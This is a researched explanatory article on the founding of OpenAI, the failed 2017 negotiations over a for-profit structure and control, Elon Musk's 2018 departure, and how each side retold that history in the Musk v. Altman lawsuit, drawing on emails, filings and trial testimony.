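# Why Elon Musk left OpenAI in 2018, and what the Musk v. Altman case revealed

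## What was OpenAI when Musk helped to found it?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was one of its founders, its co-chair and one of its largest donors. He left the board in February 2018, after the founders failed to agree on a for-profit version of the laboratory. Six years later he sued, accusing his former partners of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late.

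Sam Altman, the other co-chair, was then president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches start-ups. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same job at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever left a research post at Google to direct OpenAI's research. Musk agreed in testimony that Shivon Zilis, an adviser to him, carried messages between him and the laboratory (Ruwitch, 2026). She later joined OpenAI's board.

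The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and they chose to do it in a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit has no owners. It can pay salaries, but it has no shares to sell to investors or give to employees. It must put any surplus back into its stated purpose, so a young nonprofit laboratory depends mostly on donations. A public benefit corporation ("B-corp" in the founders' shorthand) is a for-profit company whose shareholders may take profits and sell their shares at a gain. Unlike an ordinary company, it has a charter that also names a public purpose, which the directors must weigh against the shareholders' returns.

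During the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant emails, texts and notes. The public can usually read any that lawyers attach to court filings or show to a jury, unless the judge seals them. OpenAI also published some of the founders' emails in 2024 to answer Musk. The online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges emails from both sources by date.

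### The founding emails

The story of OpenAI starts with Google's purchase in 2014 of DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies. In his *Complaint* to a San Francisco court, Musk (2024) recalled that he had tried to stop the sale by raising money to buy DeepMind himself, and that he had argued about AI with Larry Page, who ran Google. When Musk warned that machines might replace humanity, Page answered, by Musk's account, that this would be the next stage of evolution, and called him a "specist" for preferring humans. This is Musk's own memory of the quarrel, written down a decade later for a lawsuit, but the fear of Google appears throughout the emails of the time.

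On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit" and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied "Probably worth a conversation" two hours later, according to court documents reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI* by Internal Tech Emails.

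A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a fuller plan. A group of seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, a group of five would decide, and Altman proposed Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The researchers would receive a salary and shares in YC's start-ups, so that their financial gain did not depend on what they built. Altman expected an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". (To open-source software is to release its code for anyone to use.) Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

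Those three words were a reply to about a dozen proposals, several of which never happened; Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, for example, did not become a governing council. The exchange is good evidence that both men wanted a nonprofit to own the technology and wanted to share decisions about it, but weak evidence that they agreed on any particular term.

By 20 November, Altman had described the plan as a Delaware nonprofit named YC AI. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board, with two outsiders to be added later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and he thought that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He added, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary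 American company with shareholders.

OpenAI (2024) published this email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, under a heading stating that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the beginning. He did question it in the email, in one sentence that began with "probably". The remark shows that in 2015 he found a company alongside a charity acceptable. It is weaker evidence of a fixed position, because eighteen days later he was drafting a public statement that called OpenAI a non-profit.

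Brockman and Altman were planning to raise $100 million when Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch announcement. In an email on 22 November, Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." He set no date or conditions for the money. He also suggested giving staff a cash bonus that they could convert into YC stock, or possibly SpaceX stock. Neither option would have given the nonprofit's first employees a stake in OpenAI itself.

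### What OpenAI announced

On 8 December 2015, the day OpenAI was legally formed, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs of its press release. He wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. His draft described a non-profit that would spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". About an hour later, Altman sent it back with the middle paragraph reworded and the rest almost unchanged.

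Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December in *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Nine named donors, including Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business, had together committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The announcement presented the money as a joint pledge and did not mention Musk's promise, made in a private email, to make up the shortfall.

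One phrase in the announcement has two versions. In the version now on OpenAI's website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the press release with the phrase ending "as is possible safely".

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation was more restrained in tone. In it, OpenAI undertook to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". It also irrevocably dedicated its property to its stated purposes. *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), a Reuters report published by Aaj TV, notes that the word "charity" does not appear in the 2015 announcement. The omission matters little, because OpenAI later obtained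 a charity's tax status.

### What "open" meant

Within a month of OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email challenging the openness implied by its name. The sender, whose identity is concealed in the court papers, wrote on 2 January 2016 that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem. The approach was "actually very dangerous", the sender said, and might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to a Slate Star Codex blog post that made the same argument. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes.

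Sutskever replied in under an hour that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that leaves people no time to react. If such a leap occurs, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that has published everything has made it easy for someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", giving recruitment as the reason.

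Musk answered five minutes later: "Yup".

OpenAI later emphasized that word. It would be weak evidence on its own, but Musk agreed to much the same thing two other times. He had accepted Altman's "ongoing conversation" in June 2015, and in March 2016 Brockman asked him to check an answer for *Wired* magazine. Brockman had written that OpenAI gave away its research for now, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied, "Sounds good". A year later, according to passages of Musk's lawsuit quoted in *OpenAI's Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit*, he received a draft post that promised to share research "unless there is evidence that doing so would harm humanity".

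In his 2024 *Complaint*, Musk described the original deal as open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", so he did not claim that openness had been absolute. The two sides disagreed about which reasons justified secrecy. In the 2016 exchange, Sutskever gave danger as the reason, and nobody mentioned withholding technology in order to sell it.

### DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI competed with DeepMind for staff from the first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk offered to call anyone who wavered. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but that he liked the odds.

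In February 2016 Brockman set out what competitors paid. One researcher OpenAI was trying to hire earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google, while OpenAI's standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Musk told him to offer more. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a true general intelligence within two or three years was probably above 10 percent. Sutskever replied that the field still lacked key ideas and that ideas came from top people. He thought large clusters of computers helped but mattered less, though he had changed his mind about this by the summer of 2017.

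Musk was also wary of Microsoft. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI evaluate Microsoft's tools and "evangelize" them to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the condition, and the two sides agreed on a deal for $50 million of computing. Musk approved it provided that Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing. In April of that year, he had told an aide that the founders set up OpenAI to spread the power of AI widely and keep it out of the hands of "any one company or person".

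### What Musk gave, and on what terms

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the federal case, listed the payments in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. Musk paid $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so equals five quarterly donations. Just under $10 million of the total came after he had left the board.

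Other figures are in circulation, most of them higher:

- In March 2023 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million, as Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later he told CNBC that it was on the order of $50 million, according to The Tribune, which also reported that the news site TechCrunch could trace only $15 million.
- In his first lawsuit, of February 2024, he put it at more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. His lawyer's figure in Fortune (2025) was about $45 million, but for the years up to 2018.
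- OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, gave "less than $45M", a ceiling that fits $38 million as well as it fits $44 million.

The $100 million figure depends partly on what is counted. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk agreed on the witness stand that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms". But Ruwitch reported that Musk valued his money, reputation and other help together at more than $100 million.

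The drop from $44 million to $38 million is harder to explain. *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (Varona, 2025) still gave the higher figure in March 2025. By January 2026, Musk's own filing put it at about $38 million, which his lawyers called 60 percent of OpenAI's early seed funding, according to Business Recorder. The most likely reason is that discovery replaced an estimate with a count of actual payments, though the judge adopted the lower number without comment. Different dates cannot explain the drop, since the first lawsuit and the judge's list both run to 2020, and the Teslas Musk bought for four employees would not account for $6 million.

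Musk's money was hard to trace because he did not pay most of it directly to OpenAI. He gave first through YC's charitable arm, which accepted donations while OpenAI waited for its tax status, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money, and can then only advise the fund where to send it. The agreements governing Musk's payments described them as unconditional and irrevocable.

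No gift agreement or contract between Musk and OpenAI sets terms for the money he gave. Musk based his first lawsuit on a "Founding Agreement", but Fortune (2024) reported that he had failed to produce one and relied on the certificate of incorporation instead. When Gonzalez Rogers asked in 2025 why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, his lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust". In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) said that its tax filings and audited accounts had recorded no restricted gifts, and that Musk had access to those filings and never objected.

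Musk testified before trial that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source and that it stay a nonprofit. According to TechCrunch's account of the trial, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe restrictions on the donations and none did, including Musk's financial adviser Jared Birchall, his chief of staff Sam Teller, and Zilis. The emails and the announcement leave little doubt that Musk was funding what everyone involved described as a nonprofit, so Reece overstates the history in calling this testimony "really the whole case". Whether that shared description created a legal duty was a question for the courts. But nobody had written down what would happen to Musk's gifts, or to his place in OpenAI, if the founders came to think that a nonprofit could not pay for the work.

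OpenAI says that in early 2017 it began to calculate how much the computing for AGI might cost and arrived at billions of dollars a year. Its donors gave it a total of about $133 million between 2016 and 2020.

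## Why did the talks of 2017 fail, and why did Musk leave?

The founders could not agree on how much control Musk would have over a for-profit OpenAI, or on what would oblige him to give it up. Musk ended the talks on 20 September 2017 and left the board on 20 February 2018. By then he was arguing that only Tesla had any chance against Google.

### The cost of computing

In an email to Musk on 12 June 2017, which OpenAI published in 2024, Sutskever explained why OpenAI needed more computing power. He wrote that a large cluster of computers had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but not bigger ones. Engineers could now combine hundreds of chips to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could run in a similar time. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had therefore grown 10 to 100 times. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the graphics chips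 used to train neural networks, within two months. Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

On 12 July Sutskever sent a longer plan. OpenAI would go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. (He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000.) OpenAI would spend up to $12 million on hardware and $5–6 million on running costs over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to rise exponentially every year, but he thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might be large enough to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if someone had found the right algorithm.

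Musk could have paid for the first step himself, since it would cost at most $18 million and he was giving $20 million a year. But the last step would cost $10 billion, about 75 times what OpenAI's donors gave between 2016 and 2020.

The next day Musk and Brockman discussed merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, and then OpenAI's own structure. That evening Brockman texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit structure was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. Brockman was paraphrasing Musk, but he wrote within hours of the conversation, and his account is consistent with Musk's own emails. On 21 July Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's AI plans with the comment "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman proposed keeping the nonprofit until the end of 2017, starting a for-profit company for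 research and hardware in 2018, and handing over to a government project later. Musk answered that he had "a tentative game plan" of his own.

On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," Musk wrote that night. "This is the triggering event."

### What Musk asked for

Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever had raised with her over the weekend. They asked whether he required "absolute control", or whether a broader board could overrule him if everyone else disagreed. They would accept him having a lot of control if he gave a lot of time, but if he gave little time, they wanted him to have little control. They seemed to consider one demand non-negotiable, an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of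 AGI and that power would spread after the first two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should "encourage them to go start a company".

The talks went on anyway. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the equity, according to a text between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists Brockman as the text's author, while OpenAI attributed it to Zilis. The text is second-hand either way, but Musk himself testified in 2026 that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, PBS reported. OpenAI also wrote that he had insisted on being chief executive, and the founders' letters from the time support this.

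Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. The first round of investors, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors. The holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because later investors and independent directors would bring the board to twelve members and probably to sixteen. With sixteen members, he would have "a 25% influence", which he called the least he was comfortable with. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed.

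| Directors on the board | Musk's appointees | Musk's share | Votes needed to add a director | Votes available without Musk's appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 | 12 |

Musk would lose his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. But adding a director would take six of the seven votes, so any two directors could block it, and Musk's appointees could preserve his majority by doing so. The founders had the same veto, but it helped them less because a deadlock would leave Musk's majority in place.

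Musk wrote that, in his experience, sensible directors almost never fought over a single vote, and that if everyone he and his co-founders had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose". He may well have meant to let his control shrink, but the proposal did not require him to, and Zilis had told him two weeks earlier that Brockman and Sutskever wanted it to be required.

He ended the email by saying he had "a really good feeling about this". On 15 September his wealth manager, Birchall, followed his instructions and registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

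### The letter of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 19 September they were considering their final commitment, which involved a non-solicit agreement (a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff after leaving). By their account, they then realized they had made a mistake. The next afternoon they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts".

They told Musk they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless about what his control would mean for the world. The structure, they wrote, gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want this, yet the negotiation had convinced them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". As an example, they cited his demand to be chief executive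 so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he had also told them he hated being a chief executive.

Musk had argued that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever's greatest power was their freedom to quit. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They told Musk that they shared this fear, and that it was a reason not to build a company where "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

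Brockman and Sutskever raised fewer doubts about Altman. They credited him with holding firm on long-term control of AGI when they had not. But they wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve and what he would sacrifice for it. They also did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?"

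They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough, and that they "did not speak our full truth during the negotiation".

The two men wrote that they had never raised these concerns with Musk or Altman. That was not quite right, since Zilis had passed the main one to Musk on 28 August. This time, they raised it after Musk had sent a board plan, registered a company and come to think the deal was nearly done.

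Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them they could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would not fund OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". He declared the discussions over. Within the hour he added that he was not trying to force them to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

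### Five months as a nonprofit

On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and that they knew they would have to guarantee not to leave and start something else. They believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman told Zilis that he had also lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and was stepping away for ten days to think.

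Musk never got the guarantee. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis relayed in early October that Musk wanted two more seats for himself on the nonprofit's board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. Brockman testified that the period was two years, Piedmont Exedra reported. He and Sutskever held back because they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and because Musk would have remained free to start a competitor. Musk did not resume his quarterly donations, though he kept paying the rent.

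A few weeks later, according to OpenAI, Musk told them that the collapse of the for-profit plan was a happy accident, since such a company could never have raised enough money. He proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla instead, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and by November Brockman was writing in his private notes that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out.

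In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering (ICO), in which a company raises money by selling the public a new cryptocurrency. They hoped to raise $10 billion. OpenAI wrote that Musk agreed to the idea in mid-January and told them that they had solved the long-term funding problem. The emails are less clear about whether he agreed. On 21 January Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" and that he planned to consult the whole staff. Musk answered "Absolutely", agreeing to the consultation. Ten days later he wrote that he would not support the offering because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the same view.

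Musk's refusal was part of a longer and gloomier email. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had helped recruit from OpenAI to Tesla, sent him a count of the papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk wrote to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two possible remedies, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", perhaps both at once. The first would need far more donations and "highly credible people" on the board. Unless something changed, he wrote, he would publicly reduce his involvement to almost nothing.

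OpenAI's 2024 timeline summarized this as Musk predicting certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", but he did not write that on 31 January. He came to it overnight, after Karpathy sent him a longer argument. Karpathy wrote that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, that OpenAI was "burning cash", and that by publishing its research it might even be helping Google for free. He thought turning OpenAI into a company could attract investors, but building a product would distract the researchers and take too long. He preferred that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would speed up self-driving, and the extra car and truck sales would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman before four in the morning, writing that "Andrej is exactly right" and that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope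 to hold a candle to Google".

Brockman had already replied by email that he favoured expanding OpenAI and that they should try their "best to remain a non-profit". He also reported some appetite among wealthy people for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, and mentioned that Altman was working on a new way to raise money.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. By OpenAI's account, he encouraged them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and told them that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, which he thought was the only company that could obtain such sums. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had joined the previous year, challenged him in front of 50 or 60 colleagues. Achiam testified in 2026 that racing to build AGI at Tesla had sounded unsafe and reckless, and that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass" when he objected, as the Chinese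 technology site 爱范儿 reported in *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026). On 25 March Zilis reminded Musk that he was still technically a director and needed to email Altman a one-line resignation, backdated to 20 February.

### The testimony of 2026

Eight years later, Brockman told the jury that a meeting in August 2017 had begun well. Musk had recently given Teslas to several employees, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him. When the conversation turned to shares, Musk said "I decline" and came round the table so fast that Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him. Instead Musk picked up the painting and stormed out, saying that he would withhold new funding until they had settled the matter, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). In CNBC's version, which appears in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's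 Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*, he tore the painting off the wall. If Brockman is right about the date, Musk was already using his donations as leverage a month before the "Honest Thoughts" letter.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether Musk's control would have been temporary. Musk told jurors that new investors would have quickly diluted his majority, Bloomberg reported. Brockman testified that Musk would have decided for himself when to give up full control. Altman agreed that Musk had spoken of wanting control only in the early days, but testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). These accounts are compatible, because Musk was describing an intention and the other two were describing the lack of a guarantee. In his email of 13 September, Musk stated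 that intention without guaranteeing it.

Altman also recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Musk "said something like" he had not thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman as saying that Musk wanted his children to inherit control, which is a stronger claim than the words Altman recalled. Brockman's account of the chief executive post has better support, because he and Sutskever had described Musk's reasoning in nearly the same words in their 2017 letter. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported his testimony that Musk at first seemed open to Altman taking the job but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge".

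Musk blamed his partners for the breakdown. He testified that "they had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and wanted to own as much of the company as possible. Their own letter partly supports both claims, because they admitted changing their minds late and thinking too much about money. But Zilis, who had four children with Musk, testified that the four founders never all agreed to any of the ideas they discussed. She described what followed as a "weird halfway breakup", according to Local News Matters (2026).

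The witnesses disagreed about whether anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk acknowledged that he had known about the early talks but testified that Altman had reassured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). Brockman denied making any promise not to create a for-profit subsidiary, and Zilis knew of none, though neither could vouch for every conversation between Musk and Altman. The closest thing to a promise in the 2017 emails is Altman's statement that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but he did not commit there to keeping it.

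### Control, money, Google and Tesla

The talks failed more over control than over shares. Brockman called control, not equity, the issue they could not solve. He and Sutskever offered in writing to give up their equity, but they would not accept a structure that let one man keep control of AGI. Shares did cause friction. Altman testified that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya" because Musk's proposed split undervalued their work, though he conceded that Musk was offering to put in a lot of money. Brockman testified that Musk wanted a majority partly because he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Only OpenAI's side has given that figure, in Brockman's testimony and the company's own posts.

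Control only partly explains why Musk left in February. In his email of 31 January he asked for more donations and a stronger board, but did not ask to run OpenAI. He was also looking after Tesla's interests. OpenAI wrote that in early 2017 he had asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that several researchers, including Sutskever and Karpathy, spent significant time on it. He then hired Karpathy, and afterwards came to Brockman with what Brockman called "an apology and a confession". Musk had also told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with the company pitching jobs to OpenAI's people. Asked about this in court, he said "it's a free world". According to California Insider, Zilis texted Musk on the day he resigned that he might be able to get Sutskever to move to Tesla. So the conflict of interest with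 Tesla, which OpenAI publicly gave as the reason for his departure, was real.

Musk's fear of Google was also real, and it predated these plans. But the two remedies he pushed hardest, the new company in September and the later merger with Tesla, would both have put him in charge, so it is hard to separate his wish to beat Google from his wish to lead.

The best evidence that Musk had really lost faith in OpenAI comes from after he left. On 17 December 2018 Altman sent him an update that mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, and Musk replied "Sounds good". Nine days later he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough, writing "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it", and ended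 the email "I really hope I'm wrong." He probably meant it, since he had no seat on the board and no deal left to win, although he was also building a rival AI team at Tesla.

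## How did each side retell the history?

Musk and OpenAI both quoted genuine documents but tended to stop just before the words that helped the other side. Their stories also changed. Musk first claimed that his co-founders had broken an agreement in 2023, and later that they had deceived him from the start. OpenAI first said that he had left because of Tesla, and later that he had left because he could not have control.

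### The Tesla explanation

OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure on 20 February in *OpenAI supporters*, a post mainly about new donors. OpenAI said he would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization", and that his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict" because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI. It did not mention the failed talks, the proposed merger with Tesla, or Musk's warning three weeks earlier that OpenAI was heading for certain failure. Huddleston (2018) repeated OpenAI's explanation in Fortune the next day, in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*.

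The explanation was true but incomplete. The "future" conflict had already begun, since Tesla had hired Karpathy and borrowed other OpenAI researchers. Musk did keep paying the rent, but his quarterly donations had stopped in 2017. The post also said that Reid Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution", but OpenAI didn't give the background until 2024, when it wrote that Hoffman had covered salaries and running costs after Musk withheld his money.

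Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) cited eight people familiar with Musk's departure, who described a power struggle. By their account, Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, offered to take control and run it himself, and left when Altman and Brockman refused. There was a power struggle, but this account merges two proposals. Musk had asked for control of a new company in September 2017, and by early 2018 he was arguing for Tesla. Semafor also reported that he had given $100 million, the figure he had tweeted nine days earlier, and that his payments stopped after he left. The judge's later list of his payments contradicts both claims.

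Semafor's sources recalled that Musk's farewell speech dealt mainly with the conflict of interest, and that most employees did not entirely believe him. In OpenAI's later accounts of the speech, he talked about raising billions and building advanced AI at Tesla. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a plan to build a rival at Tesla was itself a conflict of interest.

### Musk's "Founding Agreement"

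By then Musk was giving his own account. On 17 February 2023 he tweeted that OpenAI, created as a nonprofit to counter Google, had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". The next month he started xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. A year later he made the same accusation in a lawsuit.

In his complaint of 29 February 2024, Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and would be open source except where safety required otherwise. He dated the breach to 2023. In March of that year OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 without publishing its design, which Musk attributed to commercial motives. He also argued that GPT-4 was already AGI, so Microsoft had no right to it, because its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. In November the board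 fired Altman, who returned within days. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had used Microsoft's leverage to force out most of the directors, and that OpenAI was now Microsoft's "de facto subsidiary". He also claimed that the new directors were ill equipped to judge when OpenAI had reached AGI.

In this version, Musk did not treat the creation of a for-profit arm as the betrayal. OpenAI had announced the arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 as a company that capped its investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit. Musk wrote that OpenAI had set it up, at least initially, to fund the nonprofit's mission "as set forth in the Founding Agreement".

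In his complaint, Musk covered the 2017 talks in two short paragraphs. He wrote that "Mr. Brockman and others" had suggested a for-profit, and that he had told them by email to go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He quoted most of that email but not the letter it answered, in which Brockman and Sutskever objected to the control he would have over a for-profit. He also didn't mention that he had registered such a company five days earlier. Musk was ending a negotiation over his own terms, but the complaint makes him appear to be defending the nonprofit against his co-founders.

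Musk also made what Brockman and Sutskever told him afterwards sound firmer than it did in an email he received at the time. According to his complaint, they conveyed that they were "resolved to continuing the non-profit structure". Zilis wrote to him on 22 September 2017 that they "would like to continue" with it, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The guarantee she mentioned was a promise not to leave and do something else, rather than a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk may have heard something firmer in conversation, but he did not cite it. He described his own departure in one sentence, which gave the date but no reason.

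### OpenAI's reply

Five days later OpenAI published *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, reported that the company had used Musk's own emails to show his support for a for-profit. Musk had supported one, but the emails were weak evidence of it. OpenAI cited four, from November 2015, January 2016, February 2018 and December 2018, and none from the months when the founders were negotiating. For that period, readers had to rely on OpenAI's account. Fred Lambert, a journalist who covers Tesla, accepted it in a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2024), complaining that Musk had spent months shaming OpenAI for a move he had agreed with, "though only if he was in control".

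OpenAI argued that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than any of the founders, "especially Elon", thought a nonprofit could raise. Brockman's private notes from November 2017, parts of which OpenAI published in 2026, support the remark about Musk. According to the notes, Musk said that donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills". The notes also record that he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by office", and that some of the donors named on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

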